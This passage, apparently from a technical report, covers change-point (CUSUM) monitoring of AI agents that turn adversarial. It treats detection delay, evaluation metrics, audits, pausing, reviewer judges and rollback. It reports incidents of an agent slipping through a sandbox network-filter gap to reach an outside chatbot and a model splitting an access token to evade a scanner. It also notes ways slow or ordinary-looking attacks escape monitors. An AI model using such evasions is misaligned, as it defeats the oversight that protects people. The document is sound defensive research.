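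The length of the test runs affects the measured delay. The table shows approximate results for the running example's CUSUM, with a limit of 54, for runs that end 50, 100 or 200 steps after the change point.

| Steps left after the change | Turned agents caught | Mean delay among those caught | Mean delay if a miss counts as all the steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | just under 40% | 35 | 44 |
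| 100 | nearly 90% | 55 | 61 |
| 200 | nearly all | 64 | 64 |

The detector is the same in every row. It appears fastest in the shortest runs because they only leave time for quick detections. A test report should therefore give the share of agents caught within a stated number of steps alongside any average delay. The last column follows Itkin's treatment of missed hallucinations and is useful for estimating harm, but only for runs of the same length.

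### What AUROC leaves out

Many papers summarise a detector by its AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the share of bad runs caught against the share of good runs wrongly flagged. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad run scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including those nobody would use. For example, a monitor could give its highest scores to the 6% of innocent runs that involve clean-up work, the next highest to all the turned agents, and the lowest to the remaining innocent runs. It would have a high AUROC of 0.94, but if false alarms were limited to 5% of runs, it would catch none of the turned agents, because the threshold would have to be above all their scores.

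Dubey got a similar result with the same kind of monitor on two collections of agent runs that other researchers had built. On AFTraj-2K, the AUROC was 0.745, but with the false-alarm rate capped at 5%, the monitor caught only 4.8% of failures, about as many as flagging 5% of runs at random would catch. On ATBench, the AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.779, but the monitor caught 31% of unsafe runs.

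AUROC also doesn't measure how quickly a detector raises an alarm. To calculate it for a CUSUM, researchers usually score each run by its highest total, so an alarm on the last step counts as much as one on the first.

Another common measure, F1, combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of bad cases caught. It is calculated at a particular threshold, but it depends on how common bad cases are in the test set. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) tested a CUSUM on equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts. On one model, its best F1 was 0.82. The results imply that, at the threshold giving that score, the CUSUM caught about 84% of attacks and flagged about 22% of harmless prompts. If only 4% of prompts were attacks, the same rates would produce about six false alarms for every attack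 caught.

### When accumulating evidence pays

Dubey's study is the largest direct test of CUSUM on agent runs so far. It covers 2,823 runs from three agent frameworks, with three small open models and Google's gemini-2.5-flash. Most of the failures were planted at a known step and included endless loops, cascades of tool errors, drift away from the goal and corrupted tool results. These are malfunctions rather than hostile acts, so the study shows how well a detector finds a change in behaviour, but not how well it finds one that an adversary is trying to hide.

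The main monitor is the CUSUM of prediction errors described earlier. Dubey compared it with a memoryless rule, which scores each step separately by its distance from healthy steps. CUSUM's advantage grew with the number of steps left after the failure began.

| Steps left after the failure began | CUSUM's lead in the share of failures caught |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 0.09 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.14 |
| 9 or more | 0.40 |

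Some of CUSUM's lead may come from better prediction, because the network that predicts each step also retains information from earlier ones. The pattern recurred on AFTraj-2K, where CUSUM caught 51% of failures with at least nine steps left and the memoryless rule caught 17%. Neither caught any failures with three or fewer steps left. Only 53 of the 771 failures in that dataset left at least nine steps, which probably explains much of the low overall catch rate. On two collections of short runs, the memoryless rule had the higher AUROC, 0.848 versus 0.777 in one and 0.665 versus 0.556 in the other.

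A learned combination of the CUSUM monitor and the memoryless rule had the highest average AUROC, at 0.826, compared with 0.802 for the CUSUM monitor alone and 0.807 for the memoryless rule alone. But on each of the eight sets of runs, the combination caught fewer failures than the better of the two methods. It makes sense mainly for a team that can't predict how long its runs will last.

The monitor did not transfer between models. When Dubey calibrated it on qwen2.5:7b and used it on llama3.1:8b with matching tasks, its AUROC was 0.527, close to chance, and it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After Dubey recalibrated it on healthy llama runs, its AUROC rose to 0.885. A team that swaps the model behind an agent should therefore not rely on the old threshold.

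Results were also weak on failures that nobody had planted. Of 30 runs with more random sampling, 11 failed on their own. Seven agents stopped without an answer, three made up a figure and one gave an answer its sources did not support. The monitors caught one of the three invented figures, and their AUROC on the whole set was between 0.31 and 0.42, worse than chance. Even after Dubey matched the baseline to the new sampling, 36% of healthy runs set off an alarm. A five-line program that looked for an empty or unfinished last step caught all seven agents that stopped without an answer. Eleven failures is a small sample, but the gap between the results on planted and natural failures is a reason to distrust a test that uses only planted ones.

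Schirmer and colleagues found evidence for the opposite approach, raising an alarm the first time a safety score crosses a single calibrated threshold. They compared this with E-valuator, which combines the whole sequence of scores, on mathematics problems, conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, and a set of single harmful or harmless answers. The simple threshold raised alarms earlier on all three. On the mathematics problems, it flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, while E-valuator flagged more of them but much later. E-valuator also caught the most on the conversations, while the simple threshold caught the most on the single answers.

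"Earlier" here means a lower average delay, which Schirmer and colleagues measured as the fraction of the run completed before the alarm, counting only the bad runs each method caught. E-valuator caught more of the wrong solutions, and its average delay would be higher if the extra ones were hard cases that it could flag only late. Delay is also measured from the start of the run, not from the first error.

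A threshold on one score worked well partly because the score already reflected earlier evidence. On the conversations, for instance, the safety model scored each turn using the whole conversation up to that point. A CUSUM that accumulates such scores counts the same evidence repeatedly unless the team models the dependence between them.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues used a signal with much less built-in memory, the entropy of the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token as it reads a prompt. This entropy measures the model's uncertainty. Their attacks were strings added to the end of a harmful request, which a program had optimised to make a model comply. These strings tend to raise the entropy for many tokens in a row, even when they read fluently. The detector compares each token's entropy with a baseline from the model's standing instructions and adds up the differences in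 a CUSUM.

On LLaMA-2-7B, this CUSUM had an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.70 for judging each token's entropy separately. Accumulating each token's improbability instead of its entropy raised F1 from 0.73 to 0.87. Across six models, the entropy CUSUM's lead over the best fixed-window rule ranged from almost nothing to 0.08. Like SafeDream, the detector subtracts only the baseline average, so its total would tend to drift upwards on a long innocent prompt. Alshaalan and Rodrigues say that entropy is a stand-in for the log-likelihood ratio and that the optimality theorems do not apply.

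These results favour accumulation when each verdict is weak, the monitor judges steps more or less separately, and the change lasts long enough to be detected. For an average run length of 10,000, the delay formula gives a detection delay of 66 steps in the running example, but only 19 with the verdicts of Anthropic's two-stage classifier. Accumulation is useless if the agent can finish its harm in three steps. A team that faces both slow and fast harm can run a CUSUM and also stop the agent immediately on any single verdict that is almost never wrong, dividing the false-alarm budget between the two.

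### How far back to audit

When the alarm sounds, an investigator can start from CUSUM's estimate of the change point, which is the step after its total was last at zero. Alshaalan and Rodrigues estimate the start of an attack string in the same way. On LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6% of their detector's alarms fell inside an attack string and the rest fell on harmless prompts, with none in the harmless text before an attack. For rules based on fixed windows, 17% to 46% of alarms fell cleanly inside the string.

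The estimate of when the agent turned can be too early or too late. In the running example, an innocent agent's total is above zero about 42% of the time, so a false positive shortly before the change can make the estimate too early. This only gives the investigator some extra reading. A late estimate is worse because the investigator may miss the first harmful acts. If the total is at zero when the agent turns, the estimate is about 11 steps late on average, because the monitor takes a few steps to flag anything and the total sometimes rises and falls back to zero before its final climb.

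The investigator can use the same scores to decide how far before the estimated change point to start the audit. Working backwards from the estimate, the investigator subtracts 1 for each unflagged step and adds 8 for each flagged one. Any step at which the sum is still −17 or higher remains a plausible change point, more than about one-twentieth as likely as the best estimate. The audit should start at the earliest such step, which is 17 steps back if the monitor flagged none of them, and nine more for each flag along the way. In the running example, this margin includes the true change point about 95% of the time.

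Auditing only from the last time the detector's running total was zero does not work for a slow attacker. At an attack rate of 7%, the total keeps falling back to zero, so most of the 50 or so harmful acts before the alarm happen before the last zero. Once a reviewer has confirmed that an agent turned, the audit should go back to a plausible cause, such as the web page that contained the injected instruction, or cover the whole run if none can be found.

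### Pausing the agent

The safest default is to pause the agent as soon as the alarm sounds and investigate afterwards. A pause is easy to reverse if the alarm turns out to be false, and it keeps the agent from doing harm during the investigation that may be hard to undo.

How quickly a pause takes effect depends on the infrastructure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that does this. According to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job to be stopped, and the software that runs the model refuses that job's next request. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay, which comes from a cache of earlier permissions. If Control Room fails or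 somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests by default. A system that relies on a detector could likewise pause the agent whenever the detector's verdicts stop arriving.

An agent that takes a step every five seconds takes seven steps in 35 seconds. At an attack rate of 20%, that means 1.4 harmful acts on average, far fewer than the 13 or so during a detection delay of 64 steps. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or program decides to stop the job.

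The decision can take much longer. CPO Magazine's *OpenAI Announces New Security Safeguards After Internal Model Crosses “Critical” Threshold* describes a rule OpenAI announced in August 2026. A human investigator should pick up highly concerning activity within 30 minutes. If the investigator can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, staff must shut the process down. If the example agent kept working for that hour, it would take 720 steps and commit about 144 harmful acts.

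A stop mechanism can also fail. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training used a gap in its sandbox's network filter to send questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert came about 12 minutes after the first successful query and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. A better detector could have saved at most about 12 minutes. Teams should therefore test the stop mechanism too, by raising an alarm on a planted run and timing how long the agent keeps working.

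### Second opinions and human review

With ten false alarms for every real one, as in the earlier cost example, a team may want a more expensive model to check each alarm before a person does. Dubey assumed that such a judge would catch 90% of failures with 2% false positives. On 161 test prompts, gemini-2.5-flash caught 55% with 5% false positives. In simulations using the assumed rates, running the judge only on suspicious steps kept 82% of the detections from judging every step. With the measured rates, it kept 43%.

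At those error rates, a judge that screened 1,000 false alarms and 100 real ones would leave 52 false alarms and 55 real ones for reviewers. This would cut their work by about 90%, but the judge would also clear 45 agents that had turned. These figures assume the judge is as accurate on runs that set off an alarm as on other runs, which is uncertain. A sensible compromise is to let the judge decide which alarms a person reads first, but not to let it end a pause.

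The judge and the monitor also missed different cases. The judge recognised all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of the cases with corrupted context, while the monitor caught every case with corrupted context. When the judge clears an alarm for corrupted context, that is therefore very weak evidence that the alarm was false.

Another arrangement runs the lightweight detector on everything and calls the compute-intensive model only when the detector's score is high. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried this with LLaMA Guard, a model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, on 17,297 prompts, of which 4.2% were attacks. The threshold with the best F1 avoided 22% of calls to one version of LLaMA Guard and 17% to another. A higher threshold avoided 42% and 34%, with F1 unchanged to two decimal places. The compute-intensive model never receives an attack that the detector missed, so for agents the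 detector's threshold should be low.

Human reviewers need to read the actions, because the verdicts alone can't show whether an alarm is false. Reading actions one at a time may not be enough. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a scanner that blocked a model from using an access token. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when the program ran. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it. The user then examines the session and may let the model continue if the alarm was false. Users know what they asked for, but they also want the task finished, so somebody else should decide on serious alarms.

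OpenAI tested this monitor by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and staff judged the missed actions to be of low severity. Replays are a good source of realistic test cases, but the model does not always misbehave again, so testers need to replay each case several times and check what the model did each time.

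### Rollback and permanent stops

A rollback restores the agent and its files to an earlier checkpoint. Dubey measured how often this rescues a failed task, using 55 runs that had ended in a wrong answer. Automatic checks, such as recalculating the agent's total from its tool results, triggered the rollback. The program returned each run to the last step where the agent had gathered facts and let the model continue from there.

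| What the model received after the rollback | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing, only a fresh attempt | 16% |
| The name of the check it had failed | 45% |
| A general instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The detailed finding, with values | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

Only the method in the second row is clearly better than a fresh attempt after allowing for the number of methods tried. The detailed findings did not help, even though 26 of the 55 contained the correct total. Across all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised task success from 52% to 73%. It fixed 25 failed runs and spoiled no correct ones. In a smaller live test where the behavioural monitor triggered a retry, retrying fixed four of five cases of goal drift and none of the other kinds of failure. When a tool was broken, the agent fetched the same broken result again.

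These agents were trying to get the answer right. Telling a hostile agent which check it failed would mainly teach it what to avoid, and rerunning it from a checkpoint would give it another chance to attack. Rollback makes more sense against an injected instruction, provided the team also removes the text containing it. The checkpoint should predate the start of the audit, because one taken at the estimated change point may already contain the agent's first harmful changes. Rollback also can't undo emails or payments the agent has already sent.

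If the reviewer confirms that the agent turned adversarial and can't remove the cause, the agent should not resume. Stopping one run may not be enough, since other agents may use the same model or have read the same document. After the incidents described above, OpenAI paused all internal access to its long-running model. It then built new tests from those incidents and restored limited access once the safeguards had passed.

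### When to reset the total

After a reviewer clears an alarm, the total is still above the limit, so the team has to lower it before the detector can continue. Resetting it to zero is right if the reviewer has established that the agent was still cooperative when the alarm went off. Any change point must then lie in the future, and the earlier verdicts provide no evidence about it.

Often the reviewer has only failed to find anything wrong, which is much weaker evidence. If a reviewer clears 95% of innocent agents but also 30% of turned ones, a clearance has a likelihood ratio of 0.30/0.95, the log of which is −1.15 nats. This is about seven units, so the clearance should lower a total of 56 to 49, and the next flagged step would raise the alarm again.

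The team can also restart the total partway between zero and the alarm limit. James Lucas and Ronald Crosier suggested in 1982 that factories restart a CUSUM at half its limit when a repair may not have fixed the fault. In the running example, restarting at 27 instead of zero cuts the time to catch an agent that is still adversarial from about 64 steps to 37. An innocent agent restarted at 27 has about a 0.6% chance of setting off another alarm before its total returns to zero.

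If the reviewer traces the alarm to a harmless new task, the team should update the baseline for that task, or the false alarms will continue. The team should also count the cleared alarms for each agent. With an average run length of 211,500 steps, an innocent agent has only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of raising two false alarms within 2,000 steps. Two cleared alarms in that time therefore suggest that either the baseline is wrong or the first reviewer missed something.

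### Outside evaluators and commercial products

Developers choose the attacks they plant, and they have an interest in a good test result. Outside evaluators can supply attacks that the developer has not seen. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) explains that measurements of monitor performance could show how much monitoring, and what kind, a powerful agent needs for safe use.

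An evaluator would want to know when the developer fixed the thresholds, how many reviewed innocent runs the claimed false-alarm rate is based on, and how the detector performs on runs the evaluator planted, including any it misses. The evaluator would also time how long a halt takes, look for agents or actions that never reach the monitor, and re-read a sample of cleared alarms. It should measure the delay in hours as well as in steps, especially for what GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* calls offline monitoring, in which a model reads transcripts of agents' work and flags suspicious activity for human review.

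Companies can already buy products that monitor agents. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service with three layers. Lightweight statistical detectors first flag unusual sessions, a second layer evaluates those sessions and gives an explanation, and a third examines individual tool calls. The service analyzes logs, so it does not slow the agent down, and it sends its findings to a security console. Customers must request access and enable it for each agent. Because the first layer filters the traffic, an attacker's sessions may never reach the second layer if they all look ordinary.

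A separate Google service looks for known attack techniques and reports them in near-real time. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists malicious programs, escapes from the agent's container and reverse shells, which give an outsider remote control of a machine. The security company Exabeam sells a product closer to change-point detection. It builds a baseline of each customer's normal human and agent activity and scores departures from it. A baseline that keeps updating can come to treat a gradual turn as normal, so the customer should ask how it is updated. Google's overview of its anomaly service gives no false-alarm rate or detection delay, so a customer would have to measure both by planting changes in its own agents' runs.
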